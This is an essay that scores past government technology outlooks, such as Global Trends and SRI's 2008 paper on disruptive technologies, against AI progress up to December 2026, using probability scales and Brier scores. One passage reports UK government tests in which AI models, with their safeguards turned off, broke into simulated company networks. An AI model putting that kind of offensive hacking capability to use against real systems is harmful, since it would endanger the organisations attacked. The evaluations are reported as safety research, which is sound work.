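# How Well Past Government Technology Outlooks Anticipated Progress in AI

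## Government technology outlooks and the AI progress they are judged against

A government technology outlook is a published official report that describes technology, or the world more broadly, years or decades ahead. Japan began a national programme of these reports in 1969 and has repeated it about every five years. US intelligence analysts started a series in 1997, and the UK defence ministry, NATO, parliamentary committees and appointed commissions have published many more. Officials use these reports when they set research budgets, plan armed forces and write laws.

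Many government technology outlooks contain statements about computers, automation or artificial intelligence (AI). Each outlook has a forecast horizon, the number of years between its publication and the date it looks ahead to. Many of these horizons had ended by December 2026, so readers can now compare the statements with what happened.

### How governments make outlooks

The best-known kind of government outlook in English is the strategic trend report, a broad survey of population, climate, economics, politics and technology. It usually ends with scenarios, which describe possible futures without predicting that they will happen. The standard example is *Global Trends*, from the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the US director of national intelligence. The council wrote an edition about every four years from 1997, timed to reach policymakers early in each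 administration. The first edition looked thirteen years ahead, and the seventh, from March 2021, looks ahead to 2040.

For that seventh edition, the analysts reviewed earlier ones for lessons, commissioned research and talked to people outside government, including high school students in Washington and civil society organisations in Africa. The report first covers four "structural forces" (demographics, environment, economics and technology), then how these affect individuals, states and the international system, and ends with five scenarios based on the main uncertainties.

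Most outlooks include a disclaimer about prediction, and the clearest is in the foreword to *Global Trends 2040*. The council writes that it does not aim at "a specific prediction of the world in 2040" and wants to help readers prepare for a range of futures. It adds that the scenarios are not predictions, and that the text is neither US policy nor the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies. The council stands behind its technology statements more firmly than behind its scenarios, though. Technology is one of the four structural forces, which it chose partly because it could offer projections about them "with a reasonable degree of confidence".

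The UK counterpart is *Global Strategic Trends*, which the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank writes for defence planners. It covers about the next thirty years.

In a Delphi survey, by contrast, organisers draw up a list of specific developments and ask a large panel of experts how important each one is and when it will arrive. They then send the list out again with the group's answers attached, so that the experts can revise their own. The method came from the United States, but Japan made it a national routine. Cuhls (2016) sets out the history of the Japanese surveys in *Shaping the Future*. Forecasting programmes in most other countries lapsed in the 1970s because they had not foreseen the oil shock, but Japan's continued. NISTEP, a research institute that now belongs to the science ministry, has run the survey since the fifth round in 1992.

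Experts in each field both choose the topics and judge them, and panels typically look about thirty years ahead. The survey is not intended for any single ministry or policy. In the early decades, the government wanted a shared picture of priorities that would steer private industry. Cuhls gives the fax machine as an example of this working. In 1972, based on the survey, ministries signalled to companies that they should pursue the technology. NISTEP also values the format because experts can disagree on paper without confronting one another.

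Cuhls, who has worked on such surveys in Germany since the 1990s, is blunter than the US council in denying that foresight is prediction. She describes it as a way to discuss and shape the future, and calls it "nonsense" to grade the answers as predictions. Yet the statements in a Delphi survey are unusually easy to check, because each pairs a development with an expected date. The Japanese series has also run long enough for later panels to judge what became of the earlier topics.

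Military technology forecasts are narrower. An armed service, a defence ministry or an alliance asks scientists which technologies will matter in war in twenty or thirty years, mostly to decide what research to fund. *STAR 21*, which a committee of the US National Research Council wrote for the Army in 1992, is typical. Since 2020, NATO's science organisation has published a trends report that looks twenty years ahead. Such forecasts usually carry a notice that the findings are the scientists' own and do not bind the body that paid for them. They often describe sensors, vehicles or weapons in engineering detail, which makes many of their claims easier to check than those in a strategic trend report.

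Advisory reports on AI itself came later. The Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, and others followed from officials, parliamentary committees, and appointed bodies such as the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which finished its work in 2021. These reports mainly make recommendations to presidents, ministers and legislators, and their statements about the future are mostly premises for that advice. Many of these statements give no date, and formal disclaimers are rare because nobody asked the writers for a forecast.

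Since 2023 governments have also backed assessments of the most advanced AI systems. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty countries, reviews the research literature. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models directly, sometimes before their release. The main readers of these assessments are ministers and regulators. The assessments often cover only the present and the next few years, and their disclaimers concern test conditions. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, AISI warns that it had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe what the public can use.

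### Language models, agents and task length

Until about 2020 most AI systems did one job each, such as playing chess or sorting photographs. Language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, can do many different jobs. To train one, developers repeatedly give it a passage, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and slightly adjust the billions of numbers inside it. Predicting all sorts of text well requires knowing a good deal of grammar, facts, arithmetic and computer code, which the model learns in the process. Further training turns it into a system that answers questions and follows instructions.

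An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, and the model names an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the work is done. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each answer, an agent can work for hours.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Official reports vary in how they define it, and some do not define it, so a claim that AGI is decades away means little unless the reader knows which definition it relies on.

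METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI agents by their time horizon, or task length. This is the time skilled people need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated each model's time horizon from the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in March 2025, had a time horizon of a little under an hour. Task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

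The pace then picked up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the doubling time had stayed at seven months from March 2025, the figure in November 2026 would have been about six hours.

How fast the task lengths are growing is better established than the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that carries over to the November tasks, the 27-hour figure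 could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

The measure is also based on software and research tasks. METR called this an important limitation in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), because AI ability varies greatly between types of task. The measure is of little use for judging outlooks that forecast nursing or farm work.

### The outcome record, 1997 to December 2026

Scoring an outlook requires a dated record of what AI could do and what effects it had. The latest entries need more explanation than the early ones.

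Two of these advances are in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI released a solution in September 2026. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on November 20 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people had ever written. A day later, a group of independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that all the steps were valid.

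The December entry concerns hacking. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

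Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours, a fastest time of 5 hours and 18 minutes, and a median cost of $168. The conditions favoured the models because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra starting access. Even so, the institute had misjudged its test. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

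| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. |
| October 2005 | Five driverless vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course in a US military research contest. |
| October 2012 | A neural network from Toronto wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1. |
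| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3, a language model that can pick up many tasks from a few examples. |
| November 2020 | DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which gains an estimated 100 million users in about two months. |
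| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. |
| February–May 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI release software agents that write, run and test code. |
| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that AISI built. |
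| September 2026 | OpenAI releases an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. |
| November 2026 | Alpöge, working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reports. |
| November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues measure a task length of up to 27 hours, against about an hour in March 2025. |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two OpenAI models break into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. |

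Machines that work in the physical world lagged. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing fleets by 2021, but never delivered it. Driverless taxis arrived city by city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service in Phoenix to the public in 2020 and had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its cars gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, roughly 357,000 a week, but drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

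Even within one city, the date robotaxis arrived depends on whether one counts limited or general public access. Waymo began admitting riders in stages in San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, but did not announce that anyone there could hail a car until October 14 (*From the road*, 2026).

Household robots are further behind. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since about 2000, but most robots in homes still do a single chore. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid helper in October 2025, and planned to have remote human operators guide it through chores it had not yet learned.

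Progress has also lagged on some desk work, chiefly work whose quality no program can check. METR's November tests included such work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results, citing MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two strongest models on Epoch's capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

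## How to turn a report into claims that can be scored

A two-hundred-page outlook may contain only a dozen sentences about AI, most of them hedged. Anyone who knows how things turned out can choose sentences that make the writers look wise or foolish. A scoring procedure has to prevent this. Most of the methods it needs already exist in research on intelligence analysis, where scholars have tried to grade official forecasts that weren't written to be graded.

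1. Score whole series. In 1997 US intelligence analysts forecast that by 2010 North Korea would be a normal state, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists this among several forecasts from that year that failed. The same edition had Saddam Hussein out of power in Iraq by 2010, as Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock recall in an article that The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) excerpts, and by then he was. A critic will quote North Korea and a defender will quote Iraq. People also tend to remember the reports that were badly wrong or oddly right, so a sample of well-known reports is skewed before anyone opens one.

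2. Copy out every statement that bears on AI, word for word, with its page number. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, did this for 14 political forecasts from US intelligence agencies and two private publishers, and ended up with 237 claims. They split compound sentences, stayed close to the original wording and kept claims that looked impossible to check. Searching for "AI" is not enough, because forecasters often write about robots or clever software without using the term.

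3. Note each claim's date, probability word and conditions. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, imagine a forecast that Bashar al-Assad will "soon" lose power in Syria. If he went into exile two years later, reasonable people could disagree about whether it came true. With a deadline of 31 December 2015 they could not. Even "by 2025" can mean the first day of the year or the last, and the scorer has to pick one for the whole series. Lehner and colleagues left out conditional claims altogether. A milder rule is to score a conditional claim only if its condition came true.

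4. Decide what would count as true before looking at what happened. With old reports nobody is innocent of the outcome, so it helps if the person who writes the test sees only the claim and takes definitions from elsewhere in the same report. Some claims have no test that they could fail. Keep those on the list with a note, because dropping them makes a vague report look as precise as a careful one.

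5. Have two people judge the outcomes separately. Lehner and colleagues gave their judges the claims in the past tense, without the documents, so that the judges could not tell whether the forecasters had expected an event or ruled it out. When two judges both reached a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. About one verdict in five was therefore open to dispute even with that much care. For outcomes that stay arguable, Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest entering a fraction, such as 0.5.

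6. List omissions separately. A development that the writers never mentioned has no probability, so it cannot enter an average. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish uncertainty, where analysts do not know how likely something is, from ignorance, where it has not occurred to them, and their method would let agencies see both. The danger is an endless list, since every report leaves out nearly everything. Count an omission only if the development already stands on the outcome record, belongs to the report's subject and happened before its end date.

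7. Compare the result with a baseline. The simplest baseline is to say 50% every time. A better one is what other people were forecasting about the same question at the time. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and put the same questions to a prediction market, where people from across the intelligence agencies could trade on the answers. Choose the baseline before computing any scores. Otherwise it is too easy to settle on whichever forecaster happened to be right.

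### Probability words and the Brier score

In 1961 US military planners put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general behind the assessment thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, argued that qualifying words should stand for definite odds. US intelligence analysts now have a fixed scale in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). An analyst who states a likelihood must choose from seven steps: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance"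 (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). To get a single number, a scorer can take the midpoint of the range, which is 0.325 for "unlikely".

Readers often interpret probability words differently from this scale. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The answers overlapped with the official range by 32% on average, and by 66% when the sentences included the numbers in brackets after the word. People were least consistent about "unlikely". In an older poll published by the CIA, analysts and policy readers both most often put "unlikely" at 20%.

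Older reports were also written before this scale existed. In 2007, US estimates listed seven terms in order, without numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest reading those terms as evenly spaced, which makes "unlikely" about 36%. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines "unlikely" as anything below 33%. A scorer should use a report's own scale where it has one, and otherwise pick one reading and show how much the scores change under others.

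The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Treating "unlikely" as a probability of 0.325 gives a score of 0.325² = 0.106 if the event did not happen and (1 − 0.325)² = 0.456 if it did.

| How to read "unlikely" | Probability | Score if the event did not happen | Score if it did |
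|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC range, middle | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.697 |
| CIA poll, most frequent answer | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| ODNI range, middle | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.456 |
| 2007 US terms, evenly spaced | 0.357 | 0.128 | 0.413 |

The choice of scale changes the score considerably. But on every scale in the table, "unlikely" scores better than a 50% guess (which always scores 0.25) if the event did not happen, and worse if it did.

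A simple count of hits and misses would lose this information. If something happens, a forecaster who called it almost certain was closer to the truth than one who called it likely, and a count treats them alike. The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is *p* but writes *q*. The score the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating a probability higher or lower than *p* makes the expected score worse. No amount of skill removes the first term. For an event whose true chance is 0.325, it is 0.219, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A single score of 0.106 is therefore weak evidence of foresight. The forecaster may have judged the odds well, or the event may simply have failed to happen, as most unlikely events do.

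The same term explains why scores on different questions are hard to compare. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, the best possible forecaster of coin tosses averages 0.25. The best possible forecaster of whether the top card in a shuffled deck is an ace always gives a probability of one in 13 and averages about 0.071 (their paper prints 0.077). The card forecaster scores better only because the question is easier.

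### *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), scored

The National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008) is a good worked example because it is short, its forecast period ended in 2025, and its main sentence about AI contains a probability word. A single report chosen for those reasons cannot be taken as representative of US outlooks in general. The consulting firm SRI Consulting Business Intelligence wrote it as a background paper for *Global Trends 2025*, and the cover carries the usual notice that the views are not official US positions.

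SRI's analysts started with 102 candidate technologies and kept the six they thought most likely to strengthen or weaken US power by 2025: technologies to slow ageing, energy storage materials, biofuels and bio-based chemicals, clean coal, service robots (robots that work outside factories) and the Internet of Things. AI was not among the six. The main text mentions it by name eight times, always in the chapter on robots. A search for the term would miss a line on page 31, in the Internet of Things chapter, which lists advances in software that acts on people's behalf as something to watch. That is a fair description of an AI agent, but it has no date or probability.

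Five statements matter most for AI.

| Page | Statement | Date | Wording | Can a scorer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Truly intelligent robots emerge | 2025 | "unlikely" | Yes |
| 22 | Robots transform geopolitics | 2025, by implication | "unlikely", unless AI advances massively | Only if AI did not advance massively |
| 22 | The non-industrial robot market reaches $15 billion | 2015 | "could" | For the size of the error only |
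| 22 | Unmanned military systems have much more autonomy | 2025 | "will" | Hardly, since "much greater" has no threshold |
| 23–24 | AI advances late and passes into other products | 2025 | scenario | For comparison only |

The geopolitics statement was conditional on how far AI advanced. AI did advance massively, so the statement no longer commits the analysts to anything. A probability for the condition itself would have been valuable, but they did not give one.

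The sentence about intelligent robots is the one to score in full. SRI's analysts wrote that "truly intelligent robots are unlikely to emerge by 2025" and named AI as the key barrier. They did not define "truly intelligent", but they contrasted such robots with single-application machines, including autonomous vehicles, which they said were already in use. A fair test is whether, by 31 December 2025, a robot in regular use could do many kinds of physical work in ordinary surroundings without a person guiding it. Waymo's taxis fail that test because they do one job, and the 1X household humanoid fails because it relies on remote operators. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics Service Robots* (2025) describes humanoid robots as being in initial practical trials. As a claim about robots, the sentence scores 0.106.

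The forecast covers an intelligent robot, which needs sensors, motors, power and basic software as well as good enough AI. To get a claim about AI alone, treat the chance of the robot as the chance of the AI multiplied by the chance that the rest is ready. On the same page, the analysts wrote that many of the other building blocks were already in place or would be by 2025. If the rest was nearly certain, "unlikely" also applies to the AI, at about 0.325. The matching test is whether, by the end of 2025, a single AI system could follow instructions on most subjects and solve hard problems that nobody had built it for. The software agents and Olympiad scores on the outcome record for 2025 show that one could, so the forecast scores 0.456, much worse than always saying 50%.

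The AI score depends on an inference, so it should be labeled as inferred and left out of any average of literal claims. It also changes with the assumptions behind that inference. If SRI's analysts gave the other parts only a 70% chance of being ready, their implied chance for AI was 0.46 and the score falls to 0.29. Someone defending the analysts could argue that controlling a body in a cluttered kitchen is itself an AI problem, so AI was still the barrier in 2025 and the sentence was right on both counts. I think that is a reasonable reading, but it makes the forecast correct only by limiting "AI" to AI for robots. An official in 2008 who wanted to know whether AI would matter by 2025 would have found no other guidance in the document.

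The market figure is simpler to score. The analysts wrote that sales of non-industrial robots "could reach $15 billion by 2015". The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 2015 sales of $4.6 billion for professional service robots and $2.2 billion for personal and household robots. The total, $6.8 billion, is 45% of the analysts' figure. The federation's categories may not match SRI's exactly, but different definitions would not easily explain so large a gap. The analysts' statement isn't false, because "could" means only that $15 billion was possible. It also gives no probability to score, so the scorer records an overestimate by a factor of 2.2.

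"Lost Patience", one of four scenarios in the robot chapter, has AI making major advances by 2025, but too late to keep investors interested in robots. Firms move the advances into other products, "especially vehicles and consumer electronics", and robots stay too expensive for many uses. This scenario comes closer to what happened in AI than anything else in the document, but its details are less accurate. Most people encountered the new AI through a website or an app, and robot makers had not given up. 1X was taking orders, and Waymo was opening in new cities.

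One of the four scenarios was bound to fit roughly, because the analysts built them to cover every combination of answers to two questions, whether the technology would advance and whether governments and industry would keep supporting it. A reader who thought the scenarios equally likely would have given the right one a 25% chance, no better than guessing. The analysts also worked out opportunities and threats only for the two extreme scenarios, one in which AI research stalls and one in which capable robots become common. "Lost Patience" got a single paragraph and no policy discussion.

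The omission is more serious than any of these errors. AlphaFold, GPT-3, ChatGPT and the first software agents all appeared within the forecast period, but the analysts foresaw no AI that writes, programs or does mathematics. The job losses they discussed were among service workers and manual labourers. They defined a technology as disruptive if it noticeably changes US geopolitical, military or economic power or social cohesion, even temporarily. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so it clearly thought AI met that standard well before 2025.

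Other official lists from the period make a useful baseline. *Turning Lists into Capabilities*, a 2007 set of slides by Rich Engel, then the council's deputy officer for science and technology, collects five of them. They came from the CIA, the research organisation RAND, an intelligence committee, SRI and Engel's own office. None includes AI by name. The nearest entries are image understanding and efficient software development, both on a CIA list from 2001. Since the other lists also omit AI, its absence from SRI's list reflects less on the firm than on how officials chose technologies at the time.

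### Whether outlooks may be scored at all

Many people who write outlooks, including Cuhls, would reject scoring them. *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, questions whether accuracy is the right measure for long-range work. If officials act on a forecast, their actions may change the future it described. Better scores could also give decision-makers false confidence in what remain guesses. On this view, long-range forecasting is useful because it makes analysts spell out assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated.

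*Foresight Myths, Debunked*, from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes *Global Trends* as a tool of public communication and argues that governments keep their best work to themselves. If so, a government's private thinking may have been better than a poor score for its public outlook suggests.

Engel's slides include a good example of the kind of scenario the objection defends. In it, ageing societies fill their homes with "proxy-bots" that workers control over the internet from anywhere in the world, and local markets for manual labour then collapse. That collapse has not happened. But 1X planned something quite like the proxy-bots in 2025, and an official who had spent an afternoon studying the scenario in 2007 would have had a head start, a benefit that a Brier score does not measure.

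People use outlooks to plan, whatever the foreword says. In June 2008, Washington Technology's *Robotic tech is potential wild card in U.S. security* was already passing the robot chapter on to federal contractors, repeating the $15 billion figure and describing robotics as an active area for them. Japanese ministries used the Delphi survey to point companies towards the fax machine. GPPi itself reports that NATO uses climate futures to work out what temperatures a helicopter must withstand in 2060. GPPi also wants futures analysis to be used afterwards to hold governments to account.

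Friedman and Zeckhauser also argue that a statement too vague to judge afterwards was probably not much use to a decision-maker beforehand. Similarly, under the US ODNI standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, and should write clearly enough that others can check their accuracy.

The concern that forecasts change the outcomes they predict applies more to some claims than to others. A sentence in a 2008 background paper clearly did not hold back intelligent robots. But a government that heeds a warning may prevent the harm and make the warning look false. Before scoring a warning, the scorer should find out whether anyone acted on it.

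The objection applies to scenarios, open questions and "what if" statements, including "Lost Patience" and the proxy-bots, which a scorer may compare with events but should not mark right or wrong. It does not apply to a dated statement with a probability word, such as the sentence on intelligent robots, or to a market figure that contractors will read as an estimate. It is also not a reason to overlook omissions. If an outlook is meant to widen its readers' thinking, leaving AI off a list of six technologies after considering 102 fails at that purpose.

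## The strategic trend reports of US intelligence and the UK defence ministry

SRI's forecast about intelligent robots was background material for *Global Trends*, which the National Intelligence Council published between 1997 and 2021. The seven editions looked ahead to 2010, 2015, 2020, 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040, so four of the end dates have passed and a fifth is close. The technology chapters of 2000, 2012 and 2021 show most clearly how the council's view of AI changed. They omit some of its AI statements, because analysts sometimes discuss AI in chapters on war or work instead.

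### From 1997 to 2008

The National Intelligence Council gave technology less weight in *Global Trends 2010* (1997), the first edition of its trend report, than in later editions. The second, *Global Trends 2015* (2000), lists a more careful examination of science and technology among its changes. During their 15 months of work on it, the analysts co-sponsored conferences with RAND on the technology of the information revolution, and a symposium with MITRE, a research corporation, on threats from future technology.

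The analysts also said their claims about population and natural resources, which extended existing trends, deserved fairly high confidence. They called their claims about technology, which summarised expert opinion, "more speculative".

The chapter on science and technology covers information technology, biotechnology, materials and nanotechnology in about two pages. It does not mention AI, although Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov three and a half years earlier. The analysts did fairly well on information technology. They expected cheap devices to spread quickly and raised the possibility of wireless internet access through hand-held devices, which smartphones had largely delivered by 2015. They also expected large numbers of cheap low-altitude satellites, but SpaceX did not begin launching its Starlink fleet until 2019.

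The driverless vehicles that crossed the desert in 2005 and the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 count as omissions, because both are on the outcome record, came before the end of 2015 and belong to the chapter's subject. Neither event had changed daily life much by December 2015, and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol came three months after the edition's end date. The omissions therefore mattered little to a diplomat who relied on the chapter, but they mattered more to an official deciding which research to fund, since the work behind both results was going on throughout the period.

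The analysts expected established technologies to develop "sidewise" into new markets, and gave new uses for "old" computer chips as their example. This general idea in the chapter fits the later history of AI surprisingly well. The network that won in 2012 ran on two graphics cards made for video games, though the analysts had no such application in mind.

They were sometimes more definite. They wrote that Beijing's capacity to control information was "likely to be sharply reduced" by 2015, which did not happen. If "likely" is taken as 0.675, the middle of the current ODNI range, that forecast scores 0.456, as badly as the inferred AI forecast in SRI's paper. The chapter makes no claim about AI definite enough to fail in this way.

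For the third edition, *Mapping the Global Future* (2004), the National Intelligence Council consulted hundreds of experts on five continents. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) called the result "eerily prescient in some ways, and totally off in others". The report's best-known success is a scenario about a new caliphate, written about ten years before Islamic State proclaimed one. The council stayed close to the list of technologies from 2000 and expected the next technological revolution to come from the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and materials.

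SRI wrote its paper for the fourth edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008). The council said the report was not meant as "an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing", but SRI's analysts did make predictions, including one about intelligent robots.

James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School and Roger George, a former CIA analyst, have also assessed the 2008 edition. *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022), Political Science Quarterly's announcement of a discussion of their article, outlines their assessment. Wirtz and George argue that scholars and intelligence officers have spent little time on why some long-range forecasts succeed, why others fail, and why some developments go unnoticed. They found several analytical biases in the edition's forecasts and one critical factor that US futures estimates in general do not consider adequately. The outline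 does not name the biases or the factor and does not mention technology, so it is no evidence either way about AI.

The discussion took place on 24 October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and three years before the edition's end date. Any review of the technology forecasts that month would therefore have missed the largest omission.

### *Global Trends 2030* and big data

Before writing *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the fifth edition in its series, the US National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic study of the first four, and it printed the main criticisms at the front of the new report. The reviewers thought the earlier editions had generally been right about the direction of change, such as China's rise and Russia's decline, but had tended "toward underestimation of the rates of change". They also asked for more on sudden breaks with trend and on second- and third-order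 consequences. Their example was the power of nations, but the advice applied at least as well to technology.

In response, the analysts separated megatrends, which they considered virtually certain, from six game-changers whose course was uncertain. One game-changer was technology, and they asked whether breakthroughs would come in time to raise productivity and solve the problems caused by population growth, rapid urbanisation and climate change. Their concern was that technology would arrive too slowly. They also consulted scientists at NASA and the Sandia and Oak Ridge laboratories, along with entrepreneurs and consultants in Silicon Valley and Santa Fe.

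*Global Trends 2030* lists three developments in information technology that could change how people live, do business and protect themselves before 2030: tools for storing and processing very large data sets, social networking, and "smart cities", where linked computer systems run transport, power and other services. AI is not on the list, and the pages on information technology, robots and vehicles mention it by name only once, in the passage on data.

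The passage describes a real problem, which was that organisations were collecting data much faster than they were learning to use it. Ideally, the analysts wrote, AI would develop together with data visualisation and better management until people got the right information at the right time without being swamped, but they added that "how rapidly—or even whether—such an evolution occurs is highly uncertain."

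The ImageNet result, which had come out about two months earlier, bore directly on this problem. The winning network had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, without hand-written rules for what a dog or a bus looks like. Such a network improves with more examples and more computing power, so a growing volume of data becomes useful for training instead of a burden. Later language models apply the same principle to text.

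The analysts had little chance to use the October contest result, which would have reached them, if at all, when the text was nearly finished. By then they had held meetings on a first draft in close to 20 countries. It was also only one result, and it involved only photographs. The stronger criticism is that they treated AI as one of several aids to handling data, on a par with good management practice, so readers had no reason to watch it in particular.

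"Highly uncertain" is difficult to score. Reading it as 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, but the analysts gave no probability, and people often use the phrase for things they consider doubtful. The sentence does show uncertainty rather than ignorance, in Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, because the analysts had considered the possibility. The claim belongs on the list with a note that it has no probability.

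The best forecast in the passage does not use the term "AI". The analysts wrote that new data tools could "enable more intuitive and humanlike interaction with computers", make knowledge easier to reach and use, and make predictive models much more accurate. This fairly describes what people now get from a chatbot. The analysts also noted that internet companies already relied on data tools for image recognition, translation and natural language processing. These are all AI tasks, but the analysts classed them as big data. They raised the effects as possibilities without identifying the technology that would produce them.

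Other claims about data were only partly right. The analysts expected advances in data storage and analysis to bring an economic boom in North America, and they were right about the place, at least, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. They also wrote that processing power was "becoming almost free". Ordinary computing did become cheap, but US limits on exports of AI chips would make no sense if every kind of computing had. The analysts did not foresee a technology whose computing needs would grow faster than the price fell.

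#### Robots, cars and tractors

The council's 2012 pages on robots resemble SRI's 2008 paper, but with a date five years later. SRI's analysts wrote that many building blocks for intelligent robots, apart from AI, were in place or would be by 2025. The council wrote that much work remained on robots' cognitive abilities, and that many of the building blocks for highly disruptive systems "could be in place by 2030".

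The strength of a claim can also change within a few lines. In the text, robots "could" remove the need for human labour in some factories, but in the table on the facing page they "will" eliminate it in some applications. Whether a scorer records a possibility or a confident forecast therefore depends on which version they copy, so both belong on the list, with the difference noted.

The analysts' cautious forecast for care robots looks right with four years to go. They expected these robots to become more autonomous and to interact with people, but to perform only specialised functions. Household robots are still about that limited. The analysts named three obstacles to better robots outside factories: understanding their surroundings, coping with the unexpected, and interacting with people. Language models have since greatly improved robots' ability to interact with people, leaving the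 other two as the main barriers.

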